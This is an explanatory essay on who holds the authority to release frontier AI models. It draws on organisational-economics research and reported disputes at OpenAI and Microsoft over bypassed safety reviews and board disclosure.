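# Executive freelancing and fragmented decision rights at frontier AI developers

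## Who decides when an AI model is released

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A new model can often do things that earlier ones could not, and some of those things are dangerous, such as finding software flaws for an attacker or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. So these companies test a model before someone with authority decides whether to release it.

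Since 2023, a number of frontier AI developers have put their procedures for release decisions in writing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes these policies as corporate protocols for testing models against severe risks, adding protections and keeping the company accountable. The first was published voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more had done so by March 2025. A later METR list includes twelve published policies, among them those of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

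A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it must do before training or releasing a model. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that insults its users or gives them poor medical advice falls far below that threshold, and companies handle such harms through other reviews. Google (2026), for example, has one forum that approves new models and separate reviews for the many applications that use them. A single product can therefore need several approvals.

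### The decisions inside one release

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision for an organisation. "The decision to release" a model consists of at least five decisions, and different people can hold the rights to them.

The launch date affects safety, although it looks less like a safety matter than the other release decisions. It determines how many weeks the testers get, and once a company has announced the date, any problem the testers find becomes a reason for an embarrassing delay. OpenAI's framework has no rule on who sets the date.

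Someone must also decide whether a review applies to a given model, feature or test. OpenAI's rule covers every frontier model it plans to release externally, as well as AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them. A model already on the market must be reviewed again if OpenAI lets customers retrain it, publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or adds significant features, and the change has made the earlier safety reports a poor guide. A minor update needs review only if the model's capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, makes the final decision in unclear cases.

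That works as long as somebody notices that a case is unclear. A product team that thinks its update is routine has no reason to ask. These mistakes are also hard to spot afterwards, because a review that never took place leaves no test results or objections on file.

When a review does apply, someone has to judge the results. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning levels and can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. Reviewers weigh the scores alongside the quality of the tests and any other evidence. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on how the company meets Californian and European rules, OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold simply because it could not rule that out. A less cautious reviewer, facing the same uncertainty, could presumably decide that the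 model had not crossed it.

Safeguards reduce danger without removing it, so someone must also decide whether to accept the remaining risk. That decision requires more than reading test results. A scientist can report that a safeguard stops nearly all harmful requests in a test, but whether that is good enough depends on what the release is worth and who would bear any harm.

The last decision is whether to halt a model in development or withdraw one already released. OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that it might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Withdrawal is usually harder because customers already depend on the model. OpenAI's framework commits it to check any evidence that its safeguards are failing and review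 whether they still suffice. On an urgent track for fast-moving dangers, the chair of the SAG works with the company's leadership but has no stated power to withdraw a model alone.

### Advice, approval, veto and override

Knowing who took part in a decision is not enough. It matters what each of them could do.

Advice is a view that the decision-maker may ignore. Approval is a yes that a step needs before it can happen. A veto is the power to block a step but not to order it. An override is a decision by a more senior person or body to set aside a reviewer's conclusion.

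Approval and veto are easy to confuse because both let a person block a release. They differ when that person does nothing. For example, if the person is away for the week, a model that needs their approval waits, but one they can only veto ships.

A sign-off, strictly speaking, is a recorded approval required before a step can go ahead. In everyday office talk, though, "Safety signed off on it" can mean either that the safety team had to agree and did, or that it sent some comments and nobody heard any more about it.

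OpenAI's framework is unusually clear about its review group's authority. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations on release, and the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, can accept or reject them. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The SAG does have the final say on unclear questions of scope.

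The SAG's advice can still carry weight. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of what it recommended. These measures make it harder for a chief executive to go against the group, but they don't prevent it.

Many organisations set out such arrangements in a RACI chart, a table that uses four letters to show each person's role in each task. The Responsible person does the work. The Accountable person answers for the result and has the final say. Those Consulted give their views before the decision, and those Informed are told about it. Several people can share each of the other roles, but the usual rule allows only one Accountable person per task. If there are two, each may assume the other is checking, or either may give approval without the other.

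The chart has no letter for a veto, so a safety lead marked C might be able to stop the launch by objecting, or might be ignored. The chart also shows only who should decide, and economists have modeled why actual control can shift away from the person with the title.

### The usual chain

A release decision at a frontier developer typically involves four parties. A test team measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. An internal review group then reads the findings and forms a view. The chief executive makes the decision, and the board of directors oversees the chief executive.

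OpenAI follows this pattern closely. Its testers compile a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) uses to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Leadership decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

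OpenAI's limits on releasing risky models depend on how the chief executive interprets them. The *Preparedness Framework* contains what reads as a flat prohibition on releasing a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar rule against releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but refers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for how deployment decisions work. Under that process, the chief executive has the final say below the board on what is sufficient and acceptable, while also answering for the company's revenue and its position against competitors. If the chief executive reads the rules loosely, the remaining check is the board, which can reverse a decision only if it knows about it.

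These rules date from April 2025. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, must then both approve the adequacy of the risk assessment and the development or release plans based on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors, are normally told afterwards. They must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers.

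Having two approvers breaks the RACI rule of one accountable person per decision, and this seems deliberate. On a plain reading of the policy, each approver can block the other, a protection that a single accountable person can't provide. However, the arrangement leaves some doubt about who answers for a bad decision.

Google says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company, complements the forum. An outsider can't tell from the forum's approval of a model whether one reluctant member could have held it back.

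### Going around the chain

A hypothetical example shows how the release process can break down within a week. A developer is testing a new model. On Monday, the head of product promises a large customer that it will launch on the first of June. On Wednesday, the chief executive, who has seen a good test report and assumes nothing more is required, tells the cloud company that will host the model that it is cleared. The safety lead believes a review is still due, because engineers have enabled the model to browse the web and make purchases since those tests.

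Each of them has a case. Launch dates are normally a product matter, the test report was good, and the new abilities may well be a significant change. But no one at the company has considered all three together. By Friday the cloud company has reserved the computers and the customer has told its staff. The company could easily have delayed the release on Monday, but now it would have to apologize to both and perhaps pay a penalty.

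The call on Wednesday is a case of executive freelancing, in which a senior leader commits the company, or acts for it, outside the agreed process and without the colleagues who share the decision. The promise on Monday may be another, depending on whether the head of product had the right to set the date alone. Nobody can readily say, which is a sign of fragmented decision rights, where several people can each approve a decision or nobody can say who decides. The two conditions make each other worse. It is hard for executives to stay within their authority when no one has defined it, and every promise made outside the process leaves colleagues less sure that the process counts.

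To show freelancing, one only has to show that there was an agreed process and that the leader acted outside it. Freelancing can come from haste, optimism or an honest misreading of who had to agree, and nobody in the example lied. If the chief executive had known that a review was outstanding and told the cloud company otherwise, that would also be deceit, a much more serious charge that requires evidence of what the executive knew at the time.

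A chief executive who hears the safety reviewers out, disagrees and orders the release is not freelancing if the company's rules allow the override, though the decision may be reckless. The same act can be freelancing at one company and allowed at another. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a chief executive who approves a release without waiting for the safety reviewers' opinion is acting within the leadership's authority, provided that the model has gone through the required tests. At Anthropic, a chief executive who approved a risk report and the release plans based on it without the Responsible Scaling Officer would be breaking the company's own policy.

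A published framework can show who was supposed to decide on a release, but not whether the required sign-off stops a senior leader who wants to go ahead, which is the central question in the documented cases. Launches that everyone supported don't help answer it, because nobody needed to be stopped. The useful evidence comes from disputes and varies in reliability. It includes sworn testimony, press reporting based on unnamed sources, and the companies' own accounts of themselves.

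## What research on organisations says about divided authority

Economists were studying sign-off on decisions decades before any AI company had a safety framework. They usually studied large corporations, whose managers make decisions with other people's money. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how such companies survive when their managers bear so little of the cost of their own mistakes.

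Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps. Someone initiates it by making a proposal, someone ratifies it by choosing whether the proposal goes ahead, people implement it, and someone monitors how well they did and rewards them accordingly. The people who propose a project usually also carry it out, because they know the work. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that companies that run on outsiders' money survive partly because no single person has exclusive charge of both management and control of the same decision.

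Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a product team can propose a launch, the chief executive approves it and the board monitors the chief executive. Proposal and approval are separate as long as the proposal comes from the team. If the chief executive promises the launch to a customer, one person has both proposed and approved it, and the board is the only remaining control.

Fama and Jensen put the board at the top of the control system because it can hire, fire and pay the most senior managers. But they think the board works only if it limits what individual managers can do, and for that it needs to hear from people below the chief executive. They therefore expect companies to protect top managers from reprisals by requiring the board's consent to dismiss them. If the chief executive can fire a safety lead without that consent, the board can't rely on the safety lead to report bad news about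 the chief executive.

A chief executive can be dominant even when the controls work. Fama and Jensen accept that dominance sometimes means the controls have failed, but they expect that most dominant chief executives are good at working with the controls, and they note that boards do remove some who seem all-powerful. An unbroken run of approved launches could mean that nobody dares object, or that the chief executive drops bad ideas before anyone has to object.

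The theory is about protecting investors, which leaves a gap when it is applied to AI. Under the theory, the owner of a small firm can both propose and approve a decision, because the owner pays for the mistakes. The founder of an AI company might lose a fortune in a botched launch, but most of the people a dangerous model could hurt own no shares in the company. Companies also learn little about rare disasters from competition, because a company could skip reviews for years and gain customers by being fast.

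### Why the better-informed party often decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders formally control a board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives may in turn approve whatever their divisions propose.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical until someone studies them. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who has learned the answer picks the project that suits the superior best. If only the subordinate has learned it, the subordinate recommends a personal favourite and the superior approves, because choosing blind could turn out worse. If neither knows anything,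 nothing happens. The superior's expected gain, before counting the effort of finding out, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where B is the value of the superior's favourite project and α is the share of that value the superior can expect when the subordinate chooses.

Suppose a chief executive studies 30% of proposed launches properly and the head of product studies 80%. The chief executive makes the choice in 30% of cases, the head of product makes it in 56% (0.7 × 0.8), and the remaining 14% do not go ahead. The chief executive signs off on every launch, but the head of product chose about two-thirds of them.

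Overload and urgency make this worse. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each. In the version of Aghion and Tirole's model where the product will soon be obsolete, each day spent checking loses a day of profit, so the superior checks less as the product's life gets shorter. A superior who trusts the subordinate enough doesn't check at all. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. A safety group that first sees a model a week before its announced launch is in much the same position.

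Better information can shift power away from the chief executive or towards them. Testers with no formal say may in effect decide whether a model is released, if the chief executive can't judge their results and relies on their advice. But the chief executive knows much more than the board about what the company has promised and to whom, so the board's right to reverse a release may give it little real power.

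Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is never worse for the superior than doing nothing, but nobody can assume this about a potentially dangerous AI model. They add in a footnote that if one of the projects would cause a loss, even an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence ruling that project out. A safety report has a similar purpose. The evidence must be what they call hard information, meaning that the recipient can verify it, so an assurance that "the tests look fine" is not enough.

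Giving a superior more power can also make subordinates less candid. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's withholds useful information for fear that a well-informed superior will overrule the subordinate's choice.

### Authority on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's account, a contract can give an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision, and a corporate charter or the law can do something similar. So a company could give its safety lead a right to block releases, and the chief executive could not revoke it.

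Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), by contrast, argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that no contract can settle decision rights inside an organisation, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority therefore exists only at the top, and everyone else has only authority that the boss can take back.

Delegated authority may still be worth having when a boss can take it back. Baker and colleagues argue that a boss can delegate informally through a "relational contract", an understanding that both sides keep because it is in their interest, without a court to enforce it. A boss who overturns a decision gets what they want today, but the staff learn that their approval means little, and they may put less work into the next review or stop raising problems. The boss will hold back as long as that future loss outweighs the immediate gain.

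A chief executive gains most from breaking the understanding when a rival is about to launch or a large contract depends on the release date, and a flagship model is likely to involve both. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for leaving minor matters alone while still overruling subordinates on important ones. So a safety lead who has delayed ten small updates has learned little about whether the chief executive will accept a delay to the next big model.

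Sign-off can still bind a chief executive. A rule made by the board can hold for as long as the board is willing to enforce it, and a contract with another company, or a statute, can give the power of approval to someone the chief executive doesn't employ. If Baker and colleagues are right, the main question about any sign-off is who could cancel it. Anthropic's rule that the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive must both approve a release is a stronger protection if the chief executive can't replace the officer.

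Aghion and Tirole's irrevocable right would give the officer more formal protection, but a determined chief executive might still reorganise the company so that the decision belonged to somebody else. The two papers may differ less in practice than in theory, since a right that is hard to get around will stop only some bosses.

### Five executives and one bad launch

If several people hold real authority over a launch, the company still has to choose how many of them must agree. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) start from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. How often an organisation makes each mistake depends on how it combines its members' judgements. In what they call a polyarchy, any one member can accept a project, while in a hierarchy every level must approve it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and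 Stiglitz, 1988) extends the mathematics to committees of any size.

Suppose five executives each approve a bad launch 10% of the time and a good one 90% of the time, and assume for now that they judge independently. If any one of them can launch, a bad launch is stopped only when all five refuse. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a bad launch goes ahead 41% of the time. If all five must agree, the probability that a bad launch goes ahead drops to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but a good launch goes ahead only 59% of the time.

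| Approvals needed, out of five | Bad launches that pass | Good launches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

A simple majority does well on both counts. Whether to require more approvals depends on the stakes, and Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for this. If good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile once the loss from a bad launch is at least nine times the gain from a good one. Requiring five instead of four is worthwhile only if the loss is at least 729 times the gain. Unanimity would be excessive for a chatbot that might embarrass the company, but a ratio of 729 seems plausible for the harms that safety frameworks call severe.

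Executives at the same company don't judge independently, because they read the same test report, or more likely the same two-page summary of it. Suppose that half of each executive's mistakes come from that shared report, so that it misleads all five executives together on 5% of bad launches. Each of them is still wrong 10% of the time. Requiring unanimity now lets through about 5% of bad launches, 5,000 times as many as if they judged independently, because the four extra approvals add very little protection when the shared report is misleading. If any one of them can launch alone, the share of bad launches that go ahead falls from 41% to about 27.5%, because their mistakes overlap.

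Pressure has a similar effect. If the chief executive speaks first, or the launch date is already public, a doubtful executive may approve because everyone else seems to be approving. Five approvals may then reflect perhaps one or two independent opinions. It would help to have the executives write down their views before the meeting, or to give some of them different evidence.

Discussion can also help a committee. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, members communicate only a yes or a no, so one who has found a fatal flaw can't explain it to the others. In a real meeting, that member might persuade the others if he or she speaks up.

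### The most optimistic person in the room

The 41% figure is an instance of a more general problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of N people who can each take an action that affects everyone. If each person independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action worthwhile, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as the group grows.

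Everyone in the model wants the common good, and their estimates are right on average. But the group's behaviour depends on its highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. In one example, a single person would act wrongly about 16% of the time, while in a group of four the chance that at least one person does so is about half. An AI company could therefore get a good deal of executive freelancing from well-meaning executives by letting each of them make promises.

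The obvious remedy is for executives to talk to each other before acting. When they can't, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person imagine being the most optimistic member of the group, with everyone else opposed, and ask whether the idea still looks worthwhile. In their example, the true values of projects have a standard deviation of one. Each person should act only if they estimate a benefit above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. An executive tempted to announce a launch alone might reasonably ask whether the others have held back because they think it is a bad idea.

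Vetoes create the reverse problem. If any one of five people can block a launch, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic person's estimate, which is why requiring unanimity stopped 41% of the good launches in the example above.

How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if computer screening has flagged possible side effects, because later testing exists to catch them. Armstrong makes exceptions for rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 considered future AI to belong to all three.

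A head of product who promises a customer a launch date before the safety review makes it harder for the reviewers to object. By the reasoning in the drug example, the promise would be excusable as long as the reviewers could still refuse, but advancing a molecule to trials does not weaken those trials.

### Models that never reach review

A scope decision determines whether a review applies at all, and it comes before everything in the table of approvals. Later stages can't catch a model that never reaches them. The effect of a scope decision is easy to calculate.

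Suppose that a bad model skips review with probability b, and that a bad model which is reviewed passes anyway with probability q. It ships with probability

b + (1 − b)q

These numbers are invented for illustration. If 20% of bad models skip review and the review wrongly passes 5% of the rest, then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% of bad models ship. Making the review perfect would reduce that only to 20%, while halving the share that skips review would reduce it to 14.5%, even with the original review.

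Halving the larger of the two probabilities, that a review approves a bad model or that a bad model skips review, reduces the risk more than halving the smaller. A company that reviews everything carelessly should therefore improve its review, while one that reviews rigorously but is casual about "minor updates" should focus on those updates. Five independent executives who must all agree would approve only 0.001% of the bad models they review, but they would not catch the 20% that never come before them.

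It is hard to know which situation a real company is in. The company can estimate q by giving its reviewers models with known faults, but skipped reviews leave few records for estimating b. The two may also be connected. An alarming model will probably attract attention and be reviewed, which lowers b, but a slow and demanding review gives product teams a reason to describe their changes as routine, which raises b. Making the review stricter could then cause more bad models to ship.

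### What a responsibility chart leaves open

An imaginary AI developer might try to settle such matters with a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed) like this one.

| Task | Head of product | Test team | Safety lead | Chief executive | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the launch date | A, R | C | C | I | – |
| Test the model | I | R | A | I | – |
| Judge whether safeguards suffice | C | C | A, R | I | I |
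| Approve the release | R | C | C | A | I |
| Withdraw a released model | R | C | C | A | I |

The chart follows the rules, with exactly one A in each row. It would also have resolved some of the confusion in the hypothetical launch described earlier, because the head of product clearly had the right to set the date.

The safety lead has the final say on whether the safeguards suffice but is only consulted on the release. If the safety lead finds the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive releases the model anyway, neither has exceeded the authority the chart gives them. A company that wants such a finding to block the release needs a separate rule saying so.

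The chart also doesn't specify when its rows apply. The web browsing in that hypothetical launch might count as a new model that needs testing and approval, or as an update that needs neither. The company could add a row for the scope decision and give the A to the safety lead, but somebody would still have to notice the change and bring it to the safety lead. It would probably do better to send the safety lead every change by default, except those on a short exempt list. That would mean more work for the safety team, and it should lower b.

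On this chart, the chief executive is only informed about the launch date. If the chief executive tells a business partner that the model will be out in June, the head of product could in principle reply that the chief executive has no authority to set the date, but most people in that job would start planning for June. In Baker and colleagues' terms, every A to the left of the chief executive's column is on loan, and the chart doesn't show whether the board would object if the chief executive took one back.

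The consultancy Bain & Company promotes an alternative called RAPID, which assigns roles for a single decision instead of for a list of tasks. The letters stand for recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. One person recommends a course of action, others give input, one person decides and others carry it out. The "agree" role is the most relevant to safety because its holder must accept the recommendation before it goes forward, which is much closer to a sign-off than the "consulted" role in RACI.

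Giving the safety lead the Agree role would prevent a product team from treating an objection as one more comment, but it wouldn't necessarily restrain the chief executive. When the person who recommends and the person who must agree can't settle their differences, they usually take the dispute to the person who decides. If that is the chief executive, the safety lead can force a discussion but can't prevail without the chief executive's consent. RAPID also needs someone to recognise that there is a decision to be made, so it doesn't solve the scope problem.

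### Evidence on clear roles

Psychologists use the term "role ambiguity" to mean, roughly, not knowing what one's job requires or what will result from one's actions. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance*, a peer-reviewed study by Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues (2008), pooled 169 samples covering 35,265 employees. Across the 114 samples on role ambiguity, which covered 22,258 people, the average correlation with job performance was −0.20, meaning that people with less clear roles tended to perform somewhat worse.

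That is a modest effect, with role ambiguity accounting for about 4% of the differences in performance (the square of the correlation). The correlation was stronger when people rated their own work (−0.24) and weaker on objective measures such as sales (−0.14, from 11 samples and 2,458 people). It was −0.20 for both managers and everyone else, but only −0.10 for managers when supervisors did the rating. Results also varied a lot between samples, so clarity may matter much more in some workplaces than it does on average. Role conflict, where different people make incompatible demands on an employee, had an even weaker link with performance, at −0.08.

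Other reviews also link role ambiguity to worse outcomes, but they differ on how much it matters. Abramis (1994), in *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance*, found only a very weak link with performance. A much larger meta-analysis of 515 studies, which HR Dive reported was due in the *Journal of Vocational Behavior* in June 2026, found ambiguity more harmful overall than role conflict or overload. HCAMag's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor* puts the number of workers studied at nearly 800,000, while People Matters' *Journal of vocational behaviour report* puts it at nearly 80,000. Neither article gives the size of the effect.

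This evidence supports RACI charts only indirectly. Gilboa and colleagues pooled correlations from studies comparing employees who felt more or less sure of their roles. A controlled test of RACI would instead compare companies that adopted a chart with similar companies that didn't. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are struggling at work could easily come to feel that nobody has told them what to do. And the studies measured how well individuals did their jobs, whereas a release decision is the work of a group.

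Consultants' surveys address decision-making more directly, but they are weaker evidence. Bain has published surveys of executives that link effective decision-making with better financial results. Bain also sells advice on decision-making, and executives at a profitable company are likely to think well of how it makes decisions. Such surveys can't show that Bain's RAPID framework caused the profits.

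Even if clear roles had a large, well-tested benefit, they would mainly help people who are confused about who decides. They would be less likely to stop a chief executive who knows that the safety lead must agree and launches without that agreement.

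## OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

Two years before any developer published a safety framework, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review new models before their public release. Either company could release an OpenAI model, OpenAI through its own products and Microsoft through its Bing search engine and other products. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

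Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a statement of its safety policies for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. OpenAI and Microsoft established the review process in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", which seems to cover its first use in a product such as Bing. Staff prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The DSB reviewed several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Microsoft then ran its own review to check that the safeguards worked in the finished product.

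Microsoft's description leaves out the members' names, the thresholds and what happened if the two companies disagreed. The word "review" could mean anything from advice to a veto. Journalists have reported that the DSB approved some features and not others, so it probably gave some kind of sign-off, but the description doesn't make clear whether a launch could go ahead without one.

The DSB's authority depended less on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, than an internal board's would have, because he could hardly have abolished it without Microsoft's agreement. But two companies, rather than one, might bypass a joint board.

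Much of the evidence about the DSB comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing the company and its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The witnesses spoke under oath, but some had interests of their own. Musk runs a competitor, xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI argued the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a rival. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, has since also founded a competitor.

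### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Several members of the non-profit board that then controlled the company have since complained that nobody told them about the launch. One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so one might hesitate to rely on her testimony alone. But TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports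 that director Tasha McCauley made the same complaint in her testimony.

OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after these events, answered Toner and McCauley in *The Economist* in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. Few people at the company seem to have expected much of ChatGPT. One employee told *The Atlantic* about a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000.

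That is a reasonable defence of launching the product, but a weaker defence of not telling the board. Directors overseeing the company could fairly expect to hear about a new public product, even a modest one. But press accounts of their complaints mention no rule that required Altman to tell them, and without such a rule it is hard to call his silence executive freelancing.

ChatGPT's launch also shows a problem with using capability thresholds to decide when to review a model. GPT-3.5 could do much the same things in November as it had in the spring, but now anyone could talk to it for free. A company that reviews models only when they become more capable might never review the launch that brings them to the most people.

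### Three features, one approval

The directors' next complaint concerned something Altman did tell them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the account by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, says that he told the directors at a board meeting in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

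Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz tell a similar story in *The New Yorker*, in which Toner asked for the documents and found that approvals were missing. Hagey's version gives the exact count. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) dates the magazine's investigation to April 2026, a year after Hagey's reporting. Both accounts draw on insiders' recollections. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Toner may well be the source of both, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

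On the podcast, Toner made the broader charge that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Toner also conceded that Altman usually had an explanation, and that it usually sounded innocuous. Here, the explanation could be that the DSB had approved two of the features subject to conditions, or that a colleague had given Altman the wrong count. Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

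Even an honest mistake would have left the directors believing that two features had passed a safety review when they had not, with no reason to ask further questions. Altman's statement was only an assurance, while the DSB's records were what Aghion and Tirole call hard information. Toner found the discrepancy only by checking the records, which the company could have attached to the board papers.

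### Bing's test in India

Also in late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on the public in India. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing that behaved so strangely in long conversations that the company limited them to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* then reported that Microsoft had been publicly testing the chatbot, under the name "Sidney", since November, and that similar problems had already appeared.

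Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified at the trial that Microsoft had deployed the model through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) TechCrunch reported that Campbell didn't think this model posed a huge risk but was concerned about the precedent, because the company would need people to follow its safety processes reliably once the technology became more powerful. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though this was a "speculative opinion".

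The accounts differ on who was responsible for the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays the *New Yorker* investigation, says that OpenAI advised against it and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Hagey's reporting, says that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* alleges only that Altman failed to tell the directors about it.

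These are quite different accusations. If OpenAI objected and Microsoft ignored it, then Microsoft bypassed the joint process, and the complaint against Altman is that the directors didn't hear about it. If Altman agreed to the test, both companies bypassed the process together. No public testimony settles which account is correct. The *New Yorker* version is less damaging to Altman and comes from a larger investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

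Microsoft might say that a limited test is not a release, and that it had its own product review. The first argument is hard to reconcile with its October 2023 statement, according to which DSB review was supposed to come before "downstream deployment" as well as before first release. Bing's Indian users were also members of the public. But the rule may have been vaguer a year before the statement. The statement's passage on the DSB cites GPT-4 as an example of a model that went through review and doesn't mention India.

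On either account, the DSB could not stop Microsoft from using a model it already had. Microsoft controlled Bing, so it could launch without anything further from OpenAI. The DSB would have had more power if OpenAI had withheld the model until the board approved it, but that would have been awkward because Microsoft also supplied the computers on which OpenAI developed its models.

### The exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

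The fourth episode is the best documented. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), published in *The Verge*, reports on a video deposition by Murati that the court played on 6 May 2026. The deposition concerned a new model that other sources identify as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

Murati testified that Altman said OpenAI's legal department had determined that the model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "No."

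After their conversation, Murati checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and later became its chief strategy officer. She said there was a "misalignment" between what Kwon and Altman were saying. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

The dispute was about whether the DSB needed to review GPT-4 Turbo at all. Nobody in this account claimed that the DSB had reviewed the model and found it safe, or that Altman had overruled its findings. Reasonable people could have disagreed about the need for a review, since GPT-4 had already been reviewed and an update might not have added much danger. Even thezvi, a severe critic of Altman, thinks that skipping the review would not have been crazy, but objects to what Altman allegedly told Murati about the lawyers.

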